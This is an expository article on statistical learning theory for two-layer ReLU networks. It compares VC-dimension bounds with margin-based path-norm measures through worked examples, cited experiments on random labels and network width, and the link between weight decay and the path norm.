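# Path-norm and margin-based capacity measures for two-layer ReLU networks, compared with VC dimension

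## Two-layer ReLU networks and what capacity means

A capacity measure is a number used in statistical learning theory to bound how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. The classical measure for neural networks, VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way), grows with the number of weights. From 2014 on, Behnam Neyshabur, Nathan Srebro and colleagues at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago argued that the size of the weights is a better guide than their number, if it is measured relative to the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score beats the others. One of their measures is the path norm, which multiplies the size of the weights into each hidden unit by the size of the weight out of it and adds up the products. Networks with a single hidden layer are the simplest setting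 for comparing the two approaches. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite results on both sides and say it is unclear whether bounds of this general kind explain how well the networks people use in practice do on new data.

### The network and its errors

A two-layer ReLU network takes an input x with d coordinates and feeds it to h hidden units. Unit j has a weight vector u_j, also with d coordinates. It forms the inner product u_j·x and outputs [u_j·x]_+, which equals the inner product when that is positive and 0 otherwise (ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit"). The network multiplies each unit's output by an output weight v_j and adds up:

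f(x) = Σ_j v_j [u_j·x]_+

With two classes, +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of f(x). With k classes, the network computes k such sums over the same hidden units, one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The number h is the width. A network with one output has h(d + 1) weights, and one with k outputs has h(d + k), the count given in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014). The formula for f(x) has no constant terms, but an extra input coordinate that always equals 1 restores them in the hidden layer, as Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*.

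In a case small enough to work by hand, the inputs are pairs (a, b), and the four training examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with label −1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with label +1. Network A has four hidden units with weight vectors (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and output weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. For the input (1, −1), the inner products are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so the units output 2, 0, 0 and 0, and f = 2. For (1, 1), the units output 0, 0, 2 and 0, and f = −2. Similarly, f = 2 for (−1, 1) and f = −2 for (−1, −1), so A classifies all four examples correctly. Because [z]_+ + [−z]_+ = |z|, the network simplifies to f_A(a, b) = |a − b| − |a + b|.

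Network B also has four hidden units, with weight vectors (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and output weights 2, 2, −2 and −2, so f_B(a, b) = 2|a − b| − 2|a|. B produces the same scores as A on the four training examples, but at the new point (1, 3), A gives −2 and B gives +2.

Each network has 12 weights for four training examples, so both are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. The ratio is higher in real cases. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units and 1,209,866 parameters on data from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The network had about 20 parameters for every image in the collection.

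The training error L̂(f) is the fraction of the n training examples that f gets wrong. The error on new data, L(f), is the probability that f gets a new example wrong, assuming that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same source. The generalisation gap is L(f) − L̂(f). In several of the papers, this gap is called "generalization error", which is easy to misread. Computing L(f) exactly requires knowing the source, so experimenters estimate it on test examples kept out of training.

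In the toy case, we can compute the gap between training error and error on new data if we assume that inputs point in every direction equally often and that the true label is −1 when a and b have the same sign and +1 otherwise. Network A makes no errors. Network B errs when a and b have the same sign and |b| > 2|a|, a region that covers about 53 of the 360 degrees, so its error on new data is about 15%. Both networks have zero training error, so the gap is 0 for A and about 15 percentage points for B. They also have the same number of weights, so neither the weight count nor the fit to the training examples shows which network has the larger gap. If the true labels followed B's rule, A would have the gap instead.

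### Why choosing a function makes training error misleading

For a function that someone fixes before seeing any data, training error is an honest estimate. It is an average of n independent trials, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that it comes out too low by t or more:

P[L(f) − L̂(f) ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With 1,000 examples, the chance of understating the error by ten percentage points is at most about two in a billion. But a training algorithm chooses f based on the data, so this guarantee no longer applies to the function it returns. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) gives the extreme case of a predictor that merely memorises the training set, which has zero training error but may do little better than random guessing on new data.

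A low training error can be misleading when the algorithm chooses from many functions. If a fair coin decides the labels of ten examples and of every future example, every function has a true error of one half. A function fixed in advance matches all ten labels with probability 1 in 1,024. But if the algorithm can choose from 1,024 functions, one for each possible labelling of the ten inputs, it can always find one that fits perfectly, even though that function's true error is still one half.

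The repair is to demand accuracy for the whole class at once. If a class F is finite, the chance that at least one of its functions has a gap of t or more is at most the sum of the individual chances, |F| e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in F:

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove the two-sided version, which has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). In the one-sided version, the added term for the class of 1,024 functions with δ = 0.05 is 0.70 with ten examples, which is too large to be useful, and 0.07 with a thousand. The term depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so the bound can still be useful for quite large classes.

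Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, training error and true error are close for every function in the class simultaneously. The guarantee therefore covers whichever function the algorithm picks from the class, regardless of how it picks it. It bounds only the gap between the two errors, so a class whose only member always predicts +1 has an excellent guarantee even though that function may be wrong half the time. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe the resulting trade-off, in which a richer class is more likely to contain a good function but its training errors are less reliable.

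### Rademacher complexity

Weights vary continuously, so a class of networks is infinite and ln|F| is no help. Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a test: how well can the class match pure noise on the sample at hand? Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general error bounds in terms of it. Let σ_1, …, σ_n be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. On a sample S of inputs x_1, …, x_n,

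Rad_S(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ]

For each draw of the signs one picks the function that correlates best with them, and then one averages over draws. Take two points and a class of two functions, f with values (+1, +1) on them and g with values (+1, −1):

| Signs | Correlation of f | Correlation of g | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
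| −1, +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 1/2. If the class contained only f, the average would be 0, because the sum for any single function averages to 0 over the random signs. If the class contained all four patterns of values, it would be 1, the maximum for functions with values ±1. Definitions differ slightly between papers. Neyshabur's thesis takes the absolute value of the sum before the supremum, which would give 1 for the class {f, g} and 1/2 for f alone. The two versions agree when the class contains the negative of each of its functions.

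To get from this number to a guarantee, let ℓ be a loss between 0 and 1, and let ℓ∘F be the class of losses that functions in F incur. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

expected loss ≤ average training loss + 2 Rad_S(ℓ∘F) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The factor 2 comes from symmetrisation, which introduces a second sample of n fresh examples. The mean of this sample's average loss is the expected loss, so the expected worst gap over the class is at most the expected worst difference between the two samples. The i-th examples of the two samples are interchangeable, so multiplying their difference in loss by a random sign σ_i doesn't change the expectation. The supremum of the difference is at most the sum of two suprema, one for each sample, and the expectation of each is a Rademacher complexity. The last term accounts for the chance that the particular sample is unrepresentative.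 With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.02, so the bound on the gap depends almost entirely on the middle term.

For classification the usual choice is a loss that charges 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct one with margin at least γ, and an amount that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 in between. It never charges less than the plain error does. Its slope is at most 1/γ, and a standard lemma then says that the loss multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. For two classes this gives

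L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + (2/γ) Rad_S(F) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where L̂_γ(f) is the average of this loss on the training set. One has to fix F and γ before seeing the data.

### The capacity of an architecture and the complexity of one network

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) uses "capacity" to mean the number of examples a class needs before training error is a reliable guide to error on new data. This is also roughly the largest number of examples on which the class can fit random labels. In the last bound, if Rad_S(F) is at most C/√n for some constant C, the middle term drops below ε once n exceeds 4C²/(γ²ε²), so capacity scales as C²/γ². Because this scaling drops the constants, Neyshabur and colleagues call it a "very crude yardstick". It is useful for comparing trends but not for predicting an error rate.

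For a large network, the bound is vacuous if the class includes every function the architecture can compute, with all settings of the weights allowed. If the network can reproduce every possible labelling of the sample with some setting of its weights, the Rademacher complexity of the resulting ±1 predictions is 1, and the bound on the error exceeds 2, although a probability is never more than 1. The bound is also the same for networks A and B, since they share an architecture.

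The alternative is a complexity measure M that assigns a number to each trained network. One candidate is the sum of the squares of all the weights, which is 12 for network A and 22 for network B. The comparison is fair because both networks give the same scores on the training examples. For any threshold α, the functions with M(f) ≤ α form a smaller class, which may have low capacity even when the full architecture does not. One then judges a trained network by the smallest such class that contains it.

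Because the threshold now depends on the data, the usual fix is to choose a list of thresholds beforehand, prove the bound for each with a smaller share of δ, and apply the one that fits. This adds little to the bound. With 20 thresholds, the 0.02 in the earlier example becomes 0.03.

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation; the theorems are about classes of models. That seems right, and it applies to norm-based bounds too, where M matters only because it defines the classes. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the point using the numbers 0 to 18 and arithmetic modulo 19. They take three observations that both the function x and a certain cubic fit exactly. Each function belongs to a different class of 361 functions, so uniform convergence gives both classes the same guarantee. The second class looks contrived only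 because they built it around the cubic after seeing the observations. A proof that low M guarantees a small gap cannot show that low-M networks do well on the problems that arise in practice.

This is why Neyshabur and colleagues (2017) require a capacity measure to meet two conditions. First, it must be possible to prove that a low value guarantees generalisation. Second, experiments must show that networks trained on real data have low values. The second condition requires both that low-complexity networks can fit real data and that the training algorithm tends to find them.

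They also list three observations that any measure depending only on the architecture leaves unexplained, and that a good measure should account for:

- The same architecture can reach zero training error on real labels, where it generalises well, and on random labels, where it cannot, so the measure should be much lower for the networks trained on real labels.
- Wider networks often predict better on new data even after training error has stopped falling, so the measure should go down as h goes up.
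- Different training methods can all reach zero training error on the same data with the same architecture and still differ on new data, so among those solutions a lower value should go with a smaller error.

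## VC dimension and why counting weights does not explain the experiments

The simplest way to apply the finite-class bound to a network is to use the fact that computers store weights with finite precision. Neyshabur points out that if each weight takes b bits, an architecture with W weights can compute at most 2^(bW) different functions. Then ln|F| is at most bW ln 2, which grows in proportion to the number of weights. VC dimension gives a similar result without any assumption about precision.

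### Shattering

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points +1 or −1, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Finding one shattered set of m points proves that the VC dimension is at least m, but proving that it is less than m requires showing that the class shatters no set of m points.

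Classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line and label one side +1 and the other −1 shatter the three corners of a triangle. If all three labels agree, a line that misses the triangle works. Otherwise, one corner differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them. These classifiers cannot shatter any set of four points. By Radon's lemma, any four points in the plane split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing them) overlap. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, for example, the groups are the two pairs of opposite corners, and the hulls overlap where the diagonals cross. A line separating the two groups would need to have any point in the overlap on both sides, which is impossible. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and the same argument gives d + 1 for flat boundaries in d dimensions, as the *Deep learning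 theory lecture notes* show.

The four training examples in the earlier toy case form a quadrilateral of this kind. Each pair of opposite corners has its own label, and the diagonals cross at the origin. No line separates the two labels, but network A fits them with four hidden units.

To turn VC dimension into a bound on error, one counts labellings instead of functions. An infinite class can still label a given set of m points in only finitely many ways. If the class has VC dimension V, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits that number to (em/V)^V once m is at least V. For lines and 20 points, the limit is just under 6,000, out of 1,048,576 conceivable labellings. The logarithm of this count, taken over the training sample and a second sample of the same size, plays the part that ln|F| played for a finite class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

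L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + C √( (V ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )

for some constant C. A more careful proof removes the factor ln n, so the term to watch is √(V/n).

### The VC dimension of a two-layer ReLU network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has VC dimension at most C·WL log W, for some constant C. They also constructed networks with VC dimension at least c·WL log(W/L), for a smaller constant c, so the upper bound cannot be improved by much. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) cites a bound of this order as an improvement, at fixed depth, on an older quadratic bound.

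A two-layer ReLU network has L = 2 and W = h(d + 1), so its VC dimension is at most about dh, up to a constant and a logarithm. The more detailed theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives an explicit figure:

V ≤ 2 + h(2d + 1) log₂( 4e(h + 2) log₂(2e(h + 2)) )

Their proof counts activation patterns. For two layers it has three steps:

1. Fix n inputs. The activation pattern records which hidden units are on, meaning that u_j·x_i is positive, for which inputs. It depends on the signs of nh inner products, each of which is linear in the dh hidden weights. A lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren limits the sign combinations of m polynomials of degree r in p variables to 2(2emr/p)^p, provided that p is at most m. There are therefore at most 2(2en/d)^(dh) activation patterns.
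2. Fix one pattern. Each score f(x_i) is now the sum of v_j(u_j·x_i) over the units that are on, which is a polynomial of degree 2 in all h(d + 1) weights. By the same lemma, the weights that produce this pattern can label the n inputs in at most 2(4en/(h(d + 1)))^(h(d + 1)) ways.
3. Multiply the two counts. If the architecture shatters the n inputs, the product is at least 2^n, and taking logarithms gives

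n ≤ 2 + dh log₂(2en/d) + h(d + 1) log₂(4en/(h(d + 1)))

The left side grows linearly in n and the right side only logarithmically, so n can exceed dh by at most a logarithmic factor.

The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues relies on specially designed networks with many layers, so it establishes nothing about the two-layer case. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* call such matching lower bounds "deceptive" because each holds for one particular architecture. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) similarly criticizes lower bounds that rely on carefully designed sparse networks.

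Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, showed directly that a two-layer network with 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLU units with constant terms can fit any real-valued labels on n points, as long as no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. Their construction handles d points at a time, using a hyperplane that passes through those points and misses all the others. Subtracting two units whose weight vectors differ by δv, for a tiny δ, and dividing by δ gives the function v·x on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. Two such pairs, with boundaries just either side of the hyperplane, cancel everywhere except in a thin slab that contains only the chosen d points. Solving d equations in d unknowns then gives a v for which v·x_i equals the desired label at each of these points.

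A network of width h can therefore shatter about dh/4 points, and its VC dimension is of order dh, up to a logarithmic factor. The construction needs large weights because it divides by a tiny number, but VC dimension does not depend on the size of the weights.

Suppose the inputs are 32 by 32 greyscale images, so d = 1,024, and there are n = 13,007 training examples. Before constants and logarithms, the term √(dh/n) is about 2.2 for a network with 64 hidden units and about 144 for one with 262,144 (2^18). Both values are above 1, so the bound is vacuous. Better constants would not help, because by Bubeck and colleagues' count, 52 hidden units are enough to fit every labelling of 13,007 points in general position, so even the 64-unit architecture has a VC dimension above n. The explicit upper bound on that architecture's VC dimension is about 1.65 million.

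### Networks that fit random labels

Even if an architecture can fit every labelling, training may not find the weights that do so. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained several standard networks by stochastic gradient descent, with the same settings as for the true labels. The networks included the one with 512 hidden units described earlier and a small version of Inception, a convolutional network for images. The runs below used no weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and no random cropping of the images.

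| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 512 units | True | 100.00% | 50.51% | 49.49 |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% | 88.73 |
| Small Inception | True | 100.00% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Small Inception | Random | 100.00% | 9.78% | 90.22 |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels had learnt nothing that carried over to new images. They had still fitted their training sets almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Even with weight decay, the 512-unit network reached 99.21% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels increased. The networks could also fit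 images of pure noise.

This result rules out any explanation based on a bound that, like the VC bound, holds for every data source and depends only on the architecture and n. Images with random labels are one such source, so for the 512-unit network the bound must be large enough to cover their gap of 89 points. It has the same value for the true labels, where the gap is 49 points. For Inception the mismatch is larger, with gaps of 90 and 14 points. The Rademacher complexity of the whole architecture cannot explain the difference either, because its definition does not use the true labels. Zhang and colleagues expected it to be close to its maximum of 1 for networks like these. They exempted bounds that restrict the class further, for instance by limiting the weights, but doubted that the norm bounds available at the time explained the results.

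They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points. Their network has n hidden units, which all share one weight vector a and differ only in a threshold b_j:

f(x) = Σ_j w_j [a·x − b_j]_+

We choose a so that the n values a·x_i are all different, and label the points in increasing order of a·x_i. We then place one threshold just before each point, so that b_1 < a·x_1 < b_2 < a·x_2 and so on. The first point activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and each later point activates one more. Each point's output therefore depends on one output weight that does not affect any earlier point, so we can solve for the weights in order.

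With three points at 1, 2 and 3, thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels +1, −1 and +1, the first equation is 0.5w_1 = 1, so w_1 = 2. The second is 1.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 = −1, so w_2 = −8, and the third gives w_3 = 16. The output weights grow because the function has to turn more sharply at each threshold to follow the alternating labels.

This construction needs many more hidden units than that of Bubeck and colleagues, but it works for any distinct points and has few free weights, because the units all use the same a. An ordinary network of width n includes it as a special case.

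### Wider networks with lower test error

Two years before the random-label experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues found that the number of weights was a poor guide to test error. In the classical account, a richer class of functions can fit the training data better, but its training error is a less reliable estimate of test error. Once a network fits the training data perfectly, extra units only enlarge the class, so test error should begin to rise.

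They trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 100 pixels and used 50,000 training examples for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. They used no weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or other explicit regularisation (measures that favour simpler solutions). Stopping early can also act as regularisation, so they trained until convergence. With the usual loss, training never converges, because larger weights always lower the loss a little more. They therefore modified the loss slightly so that it reaches exactly zero when every example has a large enough margin.

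On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as the networks grew wider. The same happened on CIFAR-10 after the networks were wide enough to reach zero training error. With 100 inputs and ten outputs, each hidden unit adds 110 weights, so an MNIST network with 455 or more units has more weights than training examples. Even beyond that width, the gap between training and test error did not grow. Training with batch conjugate gradient descent instead gave almost identical results.

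Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks were still getting closer to the true rule in ways that training error no longer showed, a gain that could outweigh the effect of a larger class. They trained a network with four hidden units on all of MNIST, including the test and validation examples, and then changed every label that disagreed with the network's prediction. For CIFAR-10 they did the same with 16 units. Networks of these sizes can have zero error on the altered data, so a wider one cannot represent the rule any better. They then trained networks of various widths on 2,000 of these examples and averaged the results over five repetitions. As width increased, test error kept falling even after training error had reached zero.

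Next they tried to cause overfitting by randomly changing 5% of the labels in the altered data. They found no significant overfitting, even though a wide network can fit the wrong labels, which could make its predictions on other examples worse. Test error again fell as width increased. Finally, they added weight decay when training on 2,000 examples with the original labels, and chose its strength on the validation examples. This reduced test error slightly, and wider networks remained better.

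Neyshabur and colleagues inferred that something other than network size was controlling capacity. A wide network can fit the training data in many ways, and they argued that the vast majority of these solutions would do badly on new data. They concluded that the training algorithm must favour solutions that are simple in some sense, and that extra units may make still simpler ones available. They did not know which notion of simplicity was relevant, but suggested a norm of the weights by analogy with matrix factorisation. The experiments show that width did not limit capacity, but they did not measure any norm, so they support the proposed explanation much less strongly.

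### What the VC bound gets wrong

None of these results contradicts the VC theorem, whose bound is close to the best possible in the worst case over data sources. Suppose an architecture shatters some set of 2n points, inputs are drawn uniformly from that set, and a fair coin toss fixes each point's label in advance. Whatever the tosses, some network of this architecture has zero error. But n training examples include at most half the points, and any learning algorithm has an even chance of being wrong on each of the others, so its expected error is at least one quarter. For some sources, then, a learner needs a number of examples of the order of the VC dimension.

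The VC bound must hold for the worst-case data source, which handwritten digits are not. It must also cover every function the architecture can compute, so it assigns the same number to all of them. It therefore explains none of the three observations that Neyshabur and colleagues listed in 2017, and it increases with width when test error does not. VC dimension may still give the better bound in some cases, such as narrow networks with plenty of data.

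A defender of VC dimension can reply that the bound need not use the largest class. One can divide δ among classes of different widths fixed in advance, as with the thresholds on a complexity measure. Let F_h contain the functions that networks with at most h hidden units can compute, and give it the share δ/(h(h + 1)). The shares add up to δ, so one can apply the bound for the smallest class that contains the trained network. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives the corresponding result for a countable set of functions with weights assigned in advance. Dividing δ this way adds only a small term to the bound, about 0.03 even at h = 2^18 with 13,007 examples.

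The reply is correct, and it keeps large networks from loosening the bounds for small ones. For the MNIST network with 32 units, √(dh/n) is about 0.25. But ranking networks by width still gives the wrong prediction. Among networks with zero training error, the narrowest has the lowest bound, so someone who relied on the ranking would stop at 32 units. At 455 units the term is close to 1, almost four times as large, although the test error was lower. The ranking also doesn't explain the results with random labels, since Zhang and colleagues used the same width for true and random labels.

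The argument for nested classes also allows networks to be ranked by the size of their weights instead of by width, but VC dimension cannot show any benefit from doing so. Multiplying every output weight v_j by a small positive number shrinks all the scores by that factor but leaves their signs, and hence the predictions, unchanged. The signs still do not change if the hidden weights are multiplied by a small positive number as well. So the networks whose weights lie below any given positive limit shatter exactly the same sets as the full architecture. A limit on the weights restricts the class only if the size of the scores also matters, which is why the norm-based bounds involve the margin.

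## The path norm and what it leaves unchanged

Neyshabur and colleagues based their 2014 analogy on a two-layer network without the ReLU. If each hidden unit outputs its inner product unchanged, a network with k outputs computes Σ_j v_j (u_j·x), where v_j is now the vector of unit j's k output weights. This equals Wx for the matrix W = Σ_j v_j u_jᵀ, so training the network amounts to factorising a matrix. Each hidden unit contributes a matrix of rank 1, so a network of width h can produce exactly the matrices of rank h or less. Limiting the width is therefore the same as limiting the rank.

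The alternative is to limit the trace norm. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank counts the nonzero ones, and the trace norm adds them up. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and nine of 0.1 has rank 10, but its trace norm is 10.9, not much more than if the nine weak directions were missing. The trace norm also has a description in terms of weights:

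‖W‖_tr = min ½ Σ_j (‖u_j‖² + ‖v_j‖²)

The minimum runs over all factorisations of W, with any number of units. A penalty on the squared weights therefore restricts W even when the width is unlimited.

According to Neyshabur and colleagues, low-norm factorisations often suit real data better than low-rank ones. They are also easier to find, because the trace norm is convex, whereas fitting a matrix of limited rank is intractable for most losses. People who use low-norm models limit the width only to save computation, and a larger width generally improves predictions. The wider ReLU networks behaved similarly, but this is weak evidence that the cause is the same. Extending the idea to these networks requires a measure of weight size that suits ReLU units.

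### Rescaling a hidden unit

For any c > 0, [cz]_+ = c[z]_+. Multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by c and dividing its output weight by c therefore changes nothing:

(v_j/c) [c u_j·x]_+ = v_j [u_j·x]_+

The sum of squared weights does change under rescaling. In the toy case it was 12 for network A and 22 for network B. Multiplying all of A's hidden weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 raises A's sum to 800.04, so B would now look better by this measure, although A still computes the same function. Because the rescaling does not change A's error on new data, a measure that is supposed to predict that error should not change either.

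Neyshabur also asked whether a ReLU network has other symmetries of this kind. His theorem implies that a two-layer network with one output has none that make only very small changes to the weights, if no output weight is 0 and no two hidden weight vectors are parallel. If two hidden units have the same weight vector, moving output weight from one to the other doesn't change the function.

Rescaling the weights leaves the function unchanged but affects gradient descent. Take a single unit with input 1. Its output is 1 both when u = v = 1 and when u = 10 and v = 0.1. Suppose the loss falls at rate 1 as the output rises, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so one step takes the first network to u = v = 1.1, with output 1.21, and the second to u = 10.01 and v = 1.1, with output 11.01. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization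 in ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses this effect as a change in the relative speeds at which the incoming and outgoing weights learn.

Rescaling can have a large effect on training in practice. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on MNIST from two starting points that computed the same function. Stochastic gradient descent did far worse from the starting point in which they had rescaled randomly chosen units. They proposed Path-SGD, a training method whose updates do not depend on the scaling.

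Researchers still use the symmetry. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) treats the scaling as something to choose on principle, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether accounting for the symmetry can tighten error bounds.

### Three path norms

Rescaling changes u_j and v_j but not their product, so a measure built from products is safe. A path runs from an input coordinate i through a hidden unit j to the output, and the product of its two weights is v_j u_ji. Write ‖u‖_1 for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates and ‖u‖_2 for its ordinary length. The three measures are

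path norm = Σ_j |v_j| ‖u_j‖_2

ℓ1-path norm = Σ_j |v_j| ‖u_j‖_1 = Σ_j Σ_i |v_j u_ji|

ℓ2-path norm = √( Σ_j v_j² ‖u_j‖_2² ) = √( Σ_j Σ_i (v_j u_ji)² )

The ℓ1-path norm adds up the absolute products over all paths, and the ℓ2-path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The path norm mixes the two by taking the square root of the sum of squares over the paths through each unit, then adding the results across units. Moving the input by a distance t changes unit j's contribution to the output by at most |v_j| ‖u_j‖_2 t, so the path norm limits how steep f can be.

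None of the three is strictly a norm on the weights, since doubling every weight multiplies all three by four. Neyshabur notes that he uses the word loosely. All three can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, adding two units with the same weight vector and output weights 1 and −1 leaves f unchanged but raises all three. One can define the path norm of a function as the smallest value over all networks that compute it, but for a trained network people usually compute it directly from its weights.

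Papers use "path norm" and similar names for different quantities, and results for one quantity can fail for another. Neyshabur's thesis uses "path-norm" for the ℓ2-path norm. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) uses "path norm" for the same quantity. *PathProx* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses "ℓ2-path-norm" for |v_j| ‖u_j‖_2, one unit's share of the path norm as defined above. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) uses "path-norm" for the sum of these shares. The "l1 path norm" in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks* (2019) is the ℓ1-path norm, extended to networks in which some connections skip layers.

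Two inequalities connect the path norm with the ℓ2-path norm. Let a_j = |v_j| ‖u_j‖_2, so that the path norm is Σ_j a_j and the ℓ2-path norm is √(Σ_j a_j²). Expanding (Σ_j a_j)² gives Σ_j a_j² plus cross terms, none of which is negative. In the other direction, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ_j 1·a_j ≤ √h √(Σ_j a_j²). Together,

ℓ2-path norm ≤ path norm ≤ √h × ℓ2-path norm

The left inequality is an equality when only one unit is active, and the right inequality is an equality when all the a_j are equal. By a similar argument within each unit, the ℓ1-path norm lies between the path norm and √d times the path norm.

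### A worked example and the effect of splitting units

For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden units might have hidden weight vectors u_1 = (3, 4) and u_2 = (1, 0) and output weights v_1 = 2 and v_2 = −1. The hidden weight vectors have lengths 5 and 1, so the path norm is 2·5 + 1·1 = 11. The products of the weights along the four paths are 6, 8, −1 and 0. Their absolute values add up to 15, and the square root of the sum of their squares is √101 ≈ 10.05. Half the sum of the squared weights is (25 + 4 + 1 + 1)/2 = 15.5.

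Unit 1 is unbalanced because its incoming weight vector u_1 has length 5 and its outgoing weight v_1 has size 2. Multiplying u_1 by √(2/5) and dividing v_1 by the same number makes both sizes √10. Half the sum of squares then falls to (10 + 10 + 1 + 1)/2 = 11, which equals the path norm.

Replacing unit 1 with k copies, each with weight vector (3, 4) and output weight 2/k, also leaves the function unchanged.

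| Network | Path norm | ℓ1-path norm | ℓ2-path norm | Half the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 15 | 10.05 | 15.5 |
| Unit 1 rebalanced | 11 | 15 | 10.05 | 11 |
| Unit 1 split into 4 | 11 | 15 | 5.10 | 51.5 |
| Unit 1 split into 100 | 11 | 15 | 1.41 | 1,251 |

Each copy contributes 10/k to the path norm, so k copies still contribute 10. Their contribution to the square of the ℓ2-path norm is k(10/k)² = 100/k, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. Half the sum of squares goes up because the copies are badly balanced, and rebalancing them brings it back to 11.

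Splitting both units into k copies divides the ℓ2-path norm by √k. If the width is unlimited, any function that a network can compute can therefore be represented with an ℓ2-path norm arbitrarily close to 0, so a small norm does not rule out any function. Multiplying the norm by √h, where h is the width, corrects for this. After the split, the width is 2k and the ℓ2-path norm is √(101/k), so the product is √202, about 14.2, for every k. A guarantee based on the ℓ2-path norm needs such a factor, and a plot of the norm against width is misleading without it.

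For the toy networks, the path norm is 4√2 (about 5.66) for A and 4√2 + 4 (about 9.66) for B. A still has the lower value, and rescaling can no longer reverse the order.

### Weight decay as a penalty on the path norm

The agreement between the path norm and the rebalanced sum of squares in the example is general. Weight decay on both layers means minimising

Σ_i loss(y_i, f(x_i)) + (λ/2) Σ_j (‖u_j‖² + v_j²)

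where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2014 that this is equivalent to minimising

Σ_i loss(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ Σ_j |v_j|, with ‖u_j‖ ≤ 1 for every j

The proof uses the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. Since (‖u_j‖ − |v_j|)² is never negative,

½ (‖u_j‖² + v_j²) ≥ ‖u_j‖ |v_j|

with equality exactly when ‖u_j‖ = |v_j|. Summing over units shows that half the sum of squares is at least the path norm. Multiplying u_j by √(|v_j|/‖u_j‖) and dividing v_j by the same factor makes the two sizes equal without changing f, so every network has a rescaled version that reaches this lower limit. (If u_j or v_j is zero, the unit contributes nothing and one can set both to zero.) The loss depends only on f, so minimising it with weight decay gives the same value as minimising it with λ times the path norm as the penalty. The path norm does not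 depend on the scaling, so we can choose the scaling in which every active u_j has length 1. The path norm is then Σ_j |v_j|.

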